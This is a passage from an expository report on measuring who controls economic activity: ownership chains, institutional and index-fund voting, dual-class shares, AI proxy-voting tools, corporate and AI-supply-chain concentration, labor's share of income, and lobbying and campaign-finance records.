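The family also elects the holding company's board, which controls the investment company's board, which controls the steelmaker's. The family can therefore choose every director of the steelmaker while being entitled to 13 percent of its income. The outside investors have a claim on the other 87 percent but cannot outvote the family at any level. Each further 51 percent holding roughly halves the family's claim, to 3.5 percent after five links, and leaves its control intact.

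The family controls the steelmaker's directors and strategy, but company law can prevent it from voting on deals in which it has a personal interest. If the steelmaker wants to buy ore from a mine that the family owns privately, for example, the family may have no vote on the purchase. According to the OECD's *The rising role of institutional investors and stewardship responsibilities* (2026), 83 percent of the jurisdictions it examined make interested parties abstain from votes on such deals, compared with 30 percent in 2014.

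### Who owns the world's wealth

Statisticians assign wealth to whoever has the right to the income from it. They count a company's value as its shareholders' wealth and a pension fund's assets as its savers', so in wealth statistics people own nearly all private wealth, even where organizations manage it.

Private wealth rose from about 350 percent of world income in 1995 to more than 500 percent in 2025, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality*. Public wealth, which is what governments own minus what they owe, stayed at 80 to 90 percent of world income. Its share of all wealth therefore fell from about a fifth to about a seventh. In East Asia, by contrast, public wealth is substantial and rising, while governments in North America and Oceania together owe more than they own.

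Measured by claims on income, then, private owners have gained on the state, but most people own very little of this wealth. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* reports that in 2025 the richest 10 percent of adults owned three-quarters of it, the richest 1 percent owned 37 percent, and the poorer half owned 2 percent. An adult in the poorer half owned about $6,500 on average. According to the introduction to the lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much as the poorer half of humanity. Billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8 percent a year over the past three decades, compared with 3.4 percent for the poorer half.

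These shares describe resources, and the same amount of money can give people very different amounts of control. Someone with $1 million in a family firm may run it, while an index fund investor with the same amount usually casts no votes in the companies the fund holds.

### From households to institutions

In 1950 American households owned almost all American shares directly. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes annual estimates that track the decline in direct ownership since then. The table divides the holdings in the Federal Reserve's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Corporate Equities; Asset, Level* by the totals in its *All Sectors; Corporate Equities; Asset, Market Value Levels*.

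| End of year | Share of US corporate equities that households and nonprofits held directly |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 93% |
| 1960 | 86% |
| 1970 | 74% |
| 1980 | 60% |
| 1990 | 49% |
| 2000 | 39% |
| 2012 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40% |

Domestic financial institutions held only about 6 percent of corporate equities in 1950, according to the Federal Reserve's *Domestic Financial Sectors; Corporate Equities; Asset, Level*. The share owned directly fell mostly before 2000, long before companies adopted modern AI, and has risen since its low in 2012.

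Since 1996 the totals have included companies that are not on a stock exchange. Judging by the Federal Reserve's *All Sectors; Public Corporate Equities; Asset, Level*, these unlisted shares were worth about $11 trillion in 2024. If households owned all of them, households would have held only 31 percent of listed shares that year. The same calculation gives 24 percent for 2012, so unlisted companies do not explain the recovery. Federal Reserve statisticians estimate the household figure largely by subtracting other sectors' holdings from the total, so it can include some holdings of investment funds.

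The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, starts with individual companies and identifies their owners. Its *Global public markets and corporate ownership* covers 46,086 listed companies, which make up 99 percent of the world's stock market value. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers and asset managers, held 47 percent of this value at the end of 2024. *Owners of the World's Listed Companies* (De La Cruz, Medina and Tang, 2019) had put the figure at 41 percent. The share varies widely between countries.

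| Country | Institutions | State | Strategic individuals | Other companies | Other free float |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 61% | 6% | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| Japan | 32% | 3% | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Mexico | 19% | 1% | 26% | 20% | 34% |
| China | 9% | 33% | 14% | 11% | 33% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2% | 79% | 3% | 4% | 12% |

Strategic individuals are mainly founders, their families and other large personal shareholders. The free float includes small investors whom the OECD cannot identify. Even if individuals owned the entire free float, they would directly own only 25 percent of American listed equity by this count. In China and Saudi Arabia, the main organizational owner is the state, so a study of funds alone would miss it.

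When a nurse's pension fund owns shares in a bank, the World Inequality Lab's wealth statistics attribute those shares to the nurse, while the OECD attributes them to an institution. The fund or its manager votes the shares, so using wealth statistics to measure control would greatly overstate the power of savers.

Laws that require companies to name their ultimate human owners do not solve this problem. Pober (2025) finds in *Who owns the largest corporations in the world?* that such laws around the world fail to account for investment through intermediaries.

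### Tracing control through the network

Ownership chains branch, cross borders and sometimes loop back on themselves. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, were the first to trace them for the whole world. Starting from 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database, they identified all the corporations' direct and indirect shareholders and every company in which the corporations held shares. The resulting network contained 600,508 people and companies and about a million ownership links.

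Shareholdings do not reveal by themselves who controls a company, so the researchers needed a rule to convert ownership into control. They tried three:

- The linear rule gives each shareholder control in proportion to shares.
- The threshold rule gives full control to anyone with more than 50 percent and none to anyone else.
- The relative rule squares each shareholder's stake and divides it by the sum of all the squared stakes, which favors a holder who is much larger than the rest.

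If one investor holds 10 percent of a company and ninety others hold 1 percent each, the largest investor's control is 10 percent under the linear rule, zero under the threshold rule and 53 percent under the relative rule. In the steelmaker example, the family's control is 13 percent under the linear rule and 100 percent under the threshold rule.

Vitali and colleagues then added up control along the chains. If *C*ᵢⱼ is holder *i*'s direct control over company *j*, and *v*ⱼ is that company's revenue, the holder's network control is

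*c*ᵢ = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ (*v*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ)

The sum covers all the companies in which *i* owns shares, and counts both each company's own revenue and whatever that company controls in turn. Walmart had one of the largest revenues in the world but zero network control, because it owned no shares in other transnational corporations.

This formula exaggerates control when ownership forms a loop. If two banks own parts of each other, control can pass around the loop many times, and an outsider with a tiny stake in one bank may receive credit for the full value of both. The researchers corrected for this by deleting links that lead back to the holder whose score they were computing, and by giving outside owners credit only for the part of a loop that its members did not own themselves.

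"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 holders had 80 percent of the control over the value of all transnational corporations. Those holders were 0.61 percent of the total, but it took 4.35 percent of holders to reach 80 percent of revenue, so control was much more concentrated than revenue. A group of 147 corporations that largely owned one another had nearly 40 percent of the control. About three-quarters of the companies in the network's core were financial intermediaries. Concentration was similar under all three rules for inferring control from share ownership, although the rules can disagree completely about who controls a particular company.

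The 80 percent is a share of a total that counts a company once for each holder that controls it. If the steelmaker has revenue of 100 and the companies above it have none, the threshold rule gives the family, the holding company and the investment company a score of 100 each, so network control adds up to 300. Comparing individuals with organizations would require counting only the last holder in each chain.

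Abeltino and colleagues describe a 1999 method for finding who ultimately controls a company. An analyst follows each chain of ownership upward through every holder with more than a fixed share of the votes, such as 20 percent, until reaching one that nobody else controls. This ultimate owner may be a person, a family, a company or a government, so the results can be used to compare individuals with organizations. The method misses the influence of shareholders below the threshold, which matters most in companies whose largest shareholders are funds with 5 or 10 percent each.

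Critics of the 2011 findings object that funds hold shares on behalf of clients and rarely try to run companies, let alone jointly. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc, but reply that its members could at least exert considerable control through votes or informal negotiation. Later evidence from Asia supports part of the objection. The OECD's *The size and the role of institutional investors* reports that investors there seldom work together to influence companies because they lack staff, distrust competitors and fear breaking rules on coordinated shareholding. The network study is strong evidence that the capacity for control was concentrated in 2007, but it does not measure how much anyone used that capacity.

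### The large index funds

An index fund buys the shares in a list, such as the S&P 500, in fixed proportions. Its manager cannot sell a company's shares just because the company is badly run, so the manager's main ways to influence the company are voting and private talks. Index funds and similar passive funds grew from 21 percent of the world's equity fund assets in 2008 to 57 percent in 2025, according to the OECD.

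The three dominant asset managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that these firms together held about 20 percent of the shares in S&P 500 companies and cast about 25 percent of the votes. Their share of votes is larger because many other shareholders do not vote. More recent OECD figures, which do not single out these three firms, show that the five largest institutional investors in an American listed company hold an average of 24 percent of its shares.

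A bloc with 25 percent of the votes cast can have far more than a quarter of the influence. A proposal needs just over a third of the other votes to pass if the bloc votes yes, and more than two-thirds if it votes no. The bloc therefore decides the outcome whenever between one-third and two-thirds of the other votes are in favor.

This calculation assumes that the three firms vote alike, which their voting records only partly support. Jan Fichtner and colleagues found in *Hidden Power of the Big Three?* (2017) that each firm coordinates the votes of its own funds centrally, and that the firms generally vote with management except in some elections of directors. In 2021 all three supported Engine No. 1, an investment firm that won three seats on ExxonMobil's board against management's wishes. Engine No. 1 owned only about 0.02 percent of the company, so it had to persuade organizations that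 held many more votes.

Fund managers who vote with a company's management may or may not have influence over it. They may be deferring to executives, as Dahl's chameleon senator did to the majority. Or executives may drop plans that they expect the funds to oppose, so the funds' influence never appears in a vote. Private talks add to the uncertainty, and the OECD finds that investors in Asia mostly rely on informal conversations with management and rarely propose resolutions. To separate deference from influence, a researcher would need dated records of these talks and of the plans that companies abandoned.

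### Returning votes to savers

Fund managers can give some of this voting power back to investors through pass-through voting, which lets investors decide how to vote the shares that correspond to their part of the fund. In most programs, investors choose from a short menu of voting policies instead of voting on each proposal, and the manager applies the chosen policy to their portion.

BlackRock opened its program to institutional clients in 2022, and by late that year clients with about a quarter of the eligible assets had joined. That is a high rate for a new program, but these clients were mainly pension funds and other institutions, so most of the votes moved from one organization to another. Individual savers would probably take part less. Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick, in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022), found that American individuals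 who own shares directly vote about 32 percent of them.

To find how much control savers have regained, a researcher has to multiply the proportion of assets that are eligible, the proportion of those whose holders take part, and the proportion of participating assets that belong to individuals. In an invented case, half of a manager's assets are eligible, investors with a quarter of those make a choice, and individuals own a tenth of the participating assets. Savers then direct

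0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125

or 1.25 percent of the manager's votes. A manager could truthfully announce that half of its assets are eligible while almost nothing changes.

Menus also leave much of the power with whoever writes the policies. A saver who picks a policy that favors climate disclosure has no say over how its author applies it to a particular oil company. Still, savers who choose among several policies can break up a manager's bloc of votes. If a manager holds 10 percent of a company and its clients split evenly between two opposing policies, their votes cancel out and the other shareholders decide.

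### Shares with extra votes

Founders can keep control without a chain of holding companies by issuing shares with different numbers of votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with a fraction *x* of all shares has

10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*)

of the votes. This exceeds one-half once *x* passes 1/11, or about 9 percent. With 13 percent of the shares, the founder has 60 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has kept control of Meta, the owner of Facebook, through shares that carry ten votes.

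In the OECD's comparison, 60 percent of countries allow companies to issue shares with different voting power, up from 44 percent in 2020. The proportion that prohibit multiple votes per share fell from 40 to 27 percent between 2020 and 2024. Governments want founders to list their companies without fear of losing control. Some countries require a time limit or periodic review so that a founder's extra votes do not last indefinitely.

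Founders' shares shift control from organizations to individuals, the opposite of the shift Coleman described. Under the control rule, a country where many companies adopt such shares will show individuals holding a growing share of power, even though only a few founders hold it. A tally of individuals against organizations should therefore also report how many people hold the individuals' share. The OECD's ownership table understates founders' power because it records the value of their shares but not the votes attached to them.

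### AI recommendations in shareholder votes

Large asset managers vote at thousands of company meetings a year. Many rely on proxy advisers, firms that research the proposals and recommend how to vote. *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (Reuters, January 7, 2026) reported on an internal memo announcing that the bank's asset management division, which manages more than $7 trillion, would stop using these firms for American companies. The division replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI tool it built. According to Banking Dive, the tool analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, and the memo described JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to end all reliance on outside advisers in its US voting.

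Accounts of the tool's role differ slightly. The law firm Fenwick's *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026) describes a platform that manages all aspects of the voting process. Private Banker International reports that it produces recommendations for portfolio managers, who would still make the decision. How often those managers depart from the recommendations is more informative than either description. Fenwick also notes that the change came amid political pressure on proxy advisers, including an executive order from President Donald Trump telling federal agencies to increase their oversight of them. Politics, as well as the quality of the software, may therefore have influenced JPMorgan's choice.

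The change affected who or what advised the people casting JPMorgan's votes. Ownership records cannot show it, because JPMorgan's clients owned the same shares before and after, and the division cast the same number of votes.

A direct measure would be the share of votes cast on AI recommendation:

*R* = votes cast as an AI system recommended / all votes cast

Researchers should weight this by shares, because one large manager can cast more votes than a thousand small ones. Suppose shareholders cast 80 million votes on a merger. One manager casts 8 million as its AI tool recommended, another casts 4 million against its own tool's advice, and a third casts 6 million on the advice of a proxy adviser that does not use AI. *R* is 8/80, or 10 percent. The other two managers' votes belong in separate columns, for rejected AI advice and for outside advice. Without a column for outside advice, a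 switch like JPMorgan's would look as if AI had taken over decisions that people used to make unaided, when it may have replaced only another firm's recommendations.

*R* does not show whether the AI changed anyone's vote, since staff might have reached the same conclusion alone. A manager could test this by choosing some proposals at random and having staff decide on them before seeing the recommendation. If staff decisions match the recommendation on 90 percent of those proposals and 99 percent of the others, the recommendation raises the probability of a matching vote by 0.09. That difference is Dahl's *M*, with the AI recommendation as the action.

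Much of the reporting system for *R* already exists. The OECD found that in 2024, 73 percent of jurisdictions required institutional investors to report how they had voted, and regulators could add a field for the source of the voting recommendation. They would need to define a recommendation broadly, as any output that favors one way of voting. Otherwise a manager could lower its score by relabeling recommendations as research. Only about half of jurisdictions have rules for proxy advisers, so in many countries an adviser could use AI without its clients knowing.

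The field should also identify the model, because managers that use the same one may vote as a bloc. Managers that switch from a shared proxy adviser to different in-house tools may vote less alike.

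## Economic statistics: how much activity runs through large organizations

Control of a company matters more when the company directs more work and production. National accounts, which add up a country's output and income, give some idea of how much organizations direct. So do business censuses and tax records, which count firms, workers and sales. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that modern industrial economies are better called "organizational economies" than "market economies".

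Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope reveals social structures and shows each firm as a solid green area. Conversable Economist's *Some ruminations from Mars on organizations and informal jobs* (2020) quotes his observation that most people in a modern economy are employees, who during the working day either do not trade or trade on behalf of the firm. For example, a purchasing manager orders $10 million of steel for the firm, and acts as an individual only when buying groceries on the way home.

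### Employees, the self-employed and unions

About one in ten American workers is self-employed, including those who have incorporated their own businesses. Worldwide the figure is a little under half, mostly because many people in poorer countries farm or trade for themselves. Simon's description therefore fits rich countries much better than the world as a whole. Self-employment is an imperfect sign of independence, because a driver who gets every job and price from one company's app still counts as self-employed.

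Large firms employ a fairly constant share of workers. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026), which summarizes research on ten rich economies, reports that the 1 percent of firms with the most employees employed roughly half of all workers throughout the twentieth century. Their share in the United States was near 60 percent in 2020.

Employees can influence their employer through a union, but the share of American employees who belong to one, called union density, fell from 20.1 percent in 1983 to 9.9 percent in 2024. Density is a poor guide to influence in some countries. In France, only about a tenth of employees are union members, but collective agreements cover more than 90 percent of all employees. Because unions are themselves organizations, a simple tally would also record their decline in the United States as a loss for organizations, not for workers.

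### A century of corporate concentration

The longest record of company size comes from American tax returns. Since 1918, the US tax authority has published tables that group corporations by size and give the number of corporations in each group and their combined finances. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitized these tables and estimated the share of the largest 1 percent of corporations. The cutoff for the top 1 percent usually falls inside a size group, so they fitted a curve to estimate how companies were distributed within that group. Simply adding up the top groups gave almost the same results.

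The top 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share held by the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent over the same period. Concentration rose earlier in manufacturing than in services and trade.

| Sector | Top 1% share of assets, 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
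| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Sales are a better guide than assets to who directs production, because assets include financial claims. If a bank lends a manufacturer the money for a factory, the loan is an asset of the bank and the factory is an asset of the manufacturer. Sales are also less concentrated than assets. The top 1 percent of corporations by sales made 60 percent of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80 percent in 2018.

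The number of companies in the top 1 percent also grew, from about 4,600 in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, because the total number of American corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. A wave of tiny new companies could raise the top 1 percent's share even if no large company grew. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by following a fixed number of companies, such as the largest 5,000, and by measuring the top 1 percent as a share of the top 10 percent, and found that concentration rose on these measures too.

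*Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) extended the work to ten economies. In most countries with data, the top 1 percent of firms made around 50 percent of sales in the 1950s and 1960s and 70 to 80 percent by the 2010s. Their share of employment barely changed, so large firms came to direct a larger share of production with about the same share of workers. The researchers suggest that automation may explain the difference, especially in manufacturing. If AI lets large companies expand without hiring, that growth won't show up in employment statistics either.

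### Market power and decision-making power

Economists often object that concentration is not the same as market power, the ability to keep prices above costs. A company may grow because it is more efficient than its rivals, and competition may remain fierce. Kwon and colleagues accept this and make no claim about market power. They also find no clear trend in corporate profits as a share of sales over the century. Other evidence suggests that market power has grown. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the average American markup over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent.

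Whether concentration appears to rise or fall can depend on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites research by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally. Another group found that concentration, measured by the HHI, fell in the median narrowly defined American market between 1994 and 2019.

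National concentration can rise while local concentration falls. Suppose ten towns of equal size have one bookshop each, all with different owners. If a chain opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales, it becomes the largest bookseller across the ten towns, but each town now has two competing bookshops instead of one.

| | Before the chain | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| HHI within each town | 1 | 0.5 |
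| HHI across all ten towns | 0.1 | 0.275 |

Readers in each town now have two shops, so the chain has probably reduced market power. But one head office now chooses the stock for half the books sold across all ten towns, where ten owners used to choose separately. The local figure is the right one for a question about prices, but the national figure is more useful for steering power because it reflects how many separate decision-makers there are. The objection is therefore strong against claims that big companies overcharge, but weaker against the claim that fewer organizations direct production.

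### Concentration in AI supply

Market boundaries are easier to draw for the inputs to AI, because many of them have no close substitute. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for successive steps in the AI supply chain as of July 2026. American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 0.18 (1,800 on their scale, where a monopoly scores 10,000).

| Market | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
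|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 0.141 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (top firm) | 0.417 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | 1 | 1 |

The model figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, so it omits everyone who goes directly to a developer. It also depends on treating companies as the holders of power. Grouping the organizations that produce leading models by country gives an HHI that rises from 0.30 in 2023 to a provisional 0.55 in 2026, because most are American or Chinese.

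A supplier at a bottleneck has power mainly because it can refuse to sell. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling the input's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent, but the chip can't be made without it. China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, began requiring licenses to export the metal in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

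Akimitsu uses cloud revenue as a stand-in for ownership of AI computing power. The three largest cloud companies earn 63 percent of that revenue, but a company that runs chips only for its own models earns no cloud revenue from them. Renting also separates ownership from control, because an AI developer that rents a data center decides what the chips compute, while the owner can decline to renew the lease. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, but a chipmaker does not normally decide what buyers do with them.

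In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped the relationships between organizations that develop, supply and use AI. They searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers, then used a language model to extract partnerships, investments, supply deals and other ties from more than 13,000 documents. Of the 50 ties they checked by hand, 45 were correct in every recorded detail and four had sources that could no longer be checked.

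The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, was low for ties between companies. It was 0.054 in computing and hardware and 0.036 in models, equivalent to about 18 and 28 equal companies. The index uses each company's fraction of the documented ties, counted by month, instead of its market share, so a small pilot project has the same weight as a chip order worth billions of dollars. The search started from model developers and found only public deals, which favors companies that issue many press releases. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would give higher concentration.

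Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen since late 2023, because the best-connected 10 percent of companies have a growing share of the network's ties. But they also report a rise in the equivalent number of equal companies (the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration), which would indicate falling concentration. Both can happen when many new companies enter with only one or two ties each. The network cannot be used to compare individuals with organizations, because the researchers removed people from it before calculating these figures.

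### Comparing companies with states

Government spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is the usual measure of the size of a state. It is about 37 percent in the United States and 57 percent in France. Some of this money pays for things the government chooses, such as schools and warships, and some goes to individuals as pensions and benefits, which the government sets but the recipients spend as they like. American governments' own consumption and investment come to only about 17 percent of GDP. Neither figure includes the effects of regulation, such as a limit on rents, which can change the lives of millions of tenants and cost the state almost nothing.

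Lists of the world's largest economic entities often rank companies alongside countries, using revenue for companies and GDP for countries. This exaggerates the size of companies because GDP counts only value added, which is a business's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells bread for $5, their revenues add up to $8, but their total value added is $5, the price of the bread.

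Measured by value added, as GDP is, Walmart is at most about a quarter of the size of Belgium, although its revenue is slightly larger than Belgium's GDP. Walmart's revenue was $681 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and Belgium's GDP was about $665 billion in 2024. But Walmart spent about $512 billion on the goods it sold and on getting them to its stores. That leaves roughly $169 billion, before subtracting the cost of electricity, advertising and other purchases. This comparison measures economic size rather than power, so it doesn't capture Belgium's authority to tax and imprison people, which Walmart lacks.

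### Labor's share of income

Value added goes either to workers as pay or to the owners of businesses and property. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines labor's share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that the share in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point.

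That series covers businesses outside farming. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described the American share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. The recent figures make that description hard to defend, though part of the gap comes from differences in definition.

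Economists disagree about why labor's share fell. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalization among the causes. David Autor and colleagues point to the growth of "superstar" firms, which pay out a smaller part of their value added as wages. Suppose two firms are the same size, and one pays 70 percent of its value added to workers while the other pays 40 percent. Labor's share is then 55 percent. If the second firm grows to produce four-fifths of the total, labor's share falls to 46 percent, even if neither firm replaces any workers with machines.

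Simcha Barkai tested the automation explanation by dividing the owners' part into the cost of capital, such as buildings and machines, and the pure profit left over. If companies had only replaced workers with machines, capital's share should have risen as labor's fell. Barkai found that both shares fell while profit's share rose, which suggests that higher markups were responsible. However, the stable employment of the largest firms gives some support to the automation explanation. Both explanations could be true, since a company can automate and raise its markup at the same time.

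AI has probably contributed little to the decline in labor's share so far. That share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent from the start of 2020 to mid-2026, according to Scheid (2026), so much of the fall happened before companies used modern AI. Scheid attributes some of the recent drop to AI adoption, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the drop mostly to older automation, investment and a slowdown in hiring after the pandemic (Shopifreaks, *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%*, 2026). *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that AI may have lowered labor's share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. The higher figure is about 2 percent of the fall since 1960, but the estimate predates the AI systems of 2026.

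Labor's share has an advantage as an indicator of AI displacement because its data series began well before AI. However, it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, as the superstar example shows, and it can stay level while AI takes over decisions. If a bank's loan officers keep their jobs and salaries but approve whatever a model recommends, labor's share does not change. It also counts all pay alike, including a chief executive's bonus, so a company could dismiss a hundred clerks and give their wages to its executives without changing the figure.

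*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes a related warning sign called "Ghost GDP", which appears when output grows faster than workers' total income. Owners tend to spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, so GDP and company earnings could keep rising for a time while consumer demand shrinks. This is a useful reason not to rely on GDP growth alone. But Ghost GDP appears exactly when labor's share falls, so it is no better than labor's share at identifying AI as the cause.

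### An AI share of GDP

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. If AI did most of the economy's work, this measure would show it directly, whereas labor's share would show only that workers were getting a smaller share of income. AI's share is hard to measure because national accounts divide income among those who receive it, and AI systems receive none. When a company pays an AI developer, the money becomes wages for the developer's staff, profit for its owners and payments to its suppliers. A statistician would have to separate AI's share from the existing labor and capital shares.

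One option is to count what the AI industry invests and sells, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) does by tracing AI through the components of GDP. Spending on data centers counts as investment, but GDP excludes the value of imported chips. The paper forecasts that as the new data centers begin selling their services, their revenue will add about as much to GDP as the spending needed to expand them. These figures can show how large the AI industry is, but not how much work AI does for other companies.

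Suppose an insurer with value added of $100 million replaces claims handlers who earned $30 million with an AI service that costs $10 million. AI accounts for 10 percent of the original value added if measured by the price of the service, and 30 percent if measured by the wages of the workers it replaced. Competition between AI developers could push the price down to $1 million, which would lower the price-based figure to 1 percent even though AI handled the same number of claims. That figure would be close to zero if the insurer switched to a free model on computers it already owned.

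## Lobbying and campaign finance records

Many large companies pay to influence government decisions because those decisions affect them so much. In the United States, organizations must report much of what they spend on lobbying (trying to persuade officials directly), and political committees must report what they raise and spend on elections. Almost all those who pay for lobbying are organizations, while individuals provide much of the money for campaigns.

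### What lobbyists have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbying firm files a quarterly report for each client. The report lists the lobbyists, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress they lobbied, and the fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*. Companies with their own lobbyists file similar reports. Neither the firms nor the companies have to state which official they spoke to or what they asked for.

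The law treats people as lobbyists only if they spend at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying. A former senator who spends 10 percent of that time calling old colleagues and the rest giving "strategic advice" does not have to register. Lobbying reports also often omit in-house expertise, because a company reports the cost of research only if it intended the research for lobbying. If a chipmaker's engineers study a fault in their product and later explain it to officials drafting a safety rule, the company does not report the cost of the study, even though the study may influence the rule more than any lobbyist does.

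The Government Accountability Office audits compliance with lobbying disclosure rules every year. Its nineteenth audit used a random sample of 101 quarterly reports. Sampling filed reports can reveal errors in them, but it cannot identify people who lobby without filing.

### Who pays for lobbying

Federal lobbying cost about $5.3 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Another count of the same filings gives $5.08 billion, up 11 percent from 2024 after inflation. Analysts have to avoid double counting when they add up the reports, because a company's total includes the fees it paid to lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees as income.

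The political scientist Lee Drutman calculated in *The Business of America Is Lobbying* (2015) that large companies and their associations spent $34 on lobbying for every $1 that unions and public-interest groups spent together. This ratio is more than a decade old, and it compares organizations only with other organizations. Individuals who act for themselves hardly appear in lobbying records.

The European Union's Transparency Register does not allow the same calculation, because companies and trade associations estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a range, such as €100,000 to €199,999, while groups without commercial interests declare their whole budget. A charity with a budget of €5 million that spends €50,000 on lobbying would look like a much bigger lobbyist than a company that spends €150,000. The EU has better records of meetings. European Commissioners and their senior officials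 publish which lobbyists they met and what they discussed, whereas American reports list only the agency or house of Congress contacted.

### Who pays for campaigns

An American can give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. But since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, people, companies and unions have been able to give unlimited amounts to super PACs, committees that spend money on elections independently of the candidates. A few donors provide much of the super PACs' money.

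| Donors | Election cycle | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billionaire families | 2024 | about a sixth of the cost of the federal elections |
| 20 largest donors and donor groups | 2026, to early October | about an eighth of all money raised |
| 100 individuals | 2026 | 64% of the money for outside groups |
| Top 1% of donors | 2026 | 98% of donations to outside groups |

The 2024 figure comes from Lake's *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* (2026), which reports that the 100 families gave $1.84 billion, or 70 percent of their total, to Republican committees. They therefore gave about $2.6 billion in all, in elections that cost about $16 billion. The figure for the 20 largest donors comes from a CNBC analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026). The last two rows come from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, as reported in Cameron's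 *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (2026). These two shares cover only outside groups, such as super PACs, which are separate from the candidates' own campaigns, so they exclude the small gifts that many people make directly to candidates. The rows cover different numbers of donors and different kinds of money, so they cannot show whether giving became more concentrated between 2024 and 2026.

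Companies gave less to the 2026 elections than rich individuals did. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that for-profit corporations had put in $646 million by the middle of the year, compared with $461 million in the whole 2024 cycle. Welch's *Billionaires Buying Elections* (2026) found that about 170 billionaire families had given $1.7 billion by late August, including $962 million from 15 of them. Welch also counts gifts from companies that the families control, so some of the money is in both totals.

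A tally of individuals against organizations would therefore show individuals ahead in campaign finance, even though nearly all Americans play almost no part in it. Labor unions, which once pooled the money of ordinary workers, have disappeared from the 40 largest midterm donors since 2010, while the cryptocurrency industry has surged, according to *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026).

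How much of Elon Musk's political giving counts as individual money depends on the attribution rule. OpenSecrets attributes $445.5 million of the 2026 money to him, but official records list slightly over $110 million in contributions from him as an individual as of mid-October. Other money moved through entities such as the Elon Musk Revocable Trust and a company called United States of America Inc. A researcher who classified each contribution by the name on it could count up to three-quarters of Musk's money as coming from organizations.

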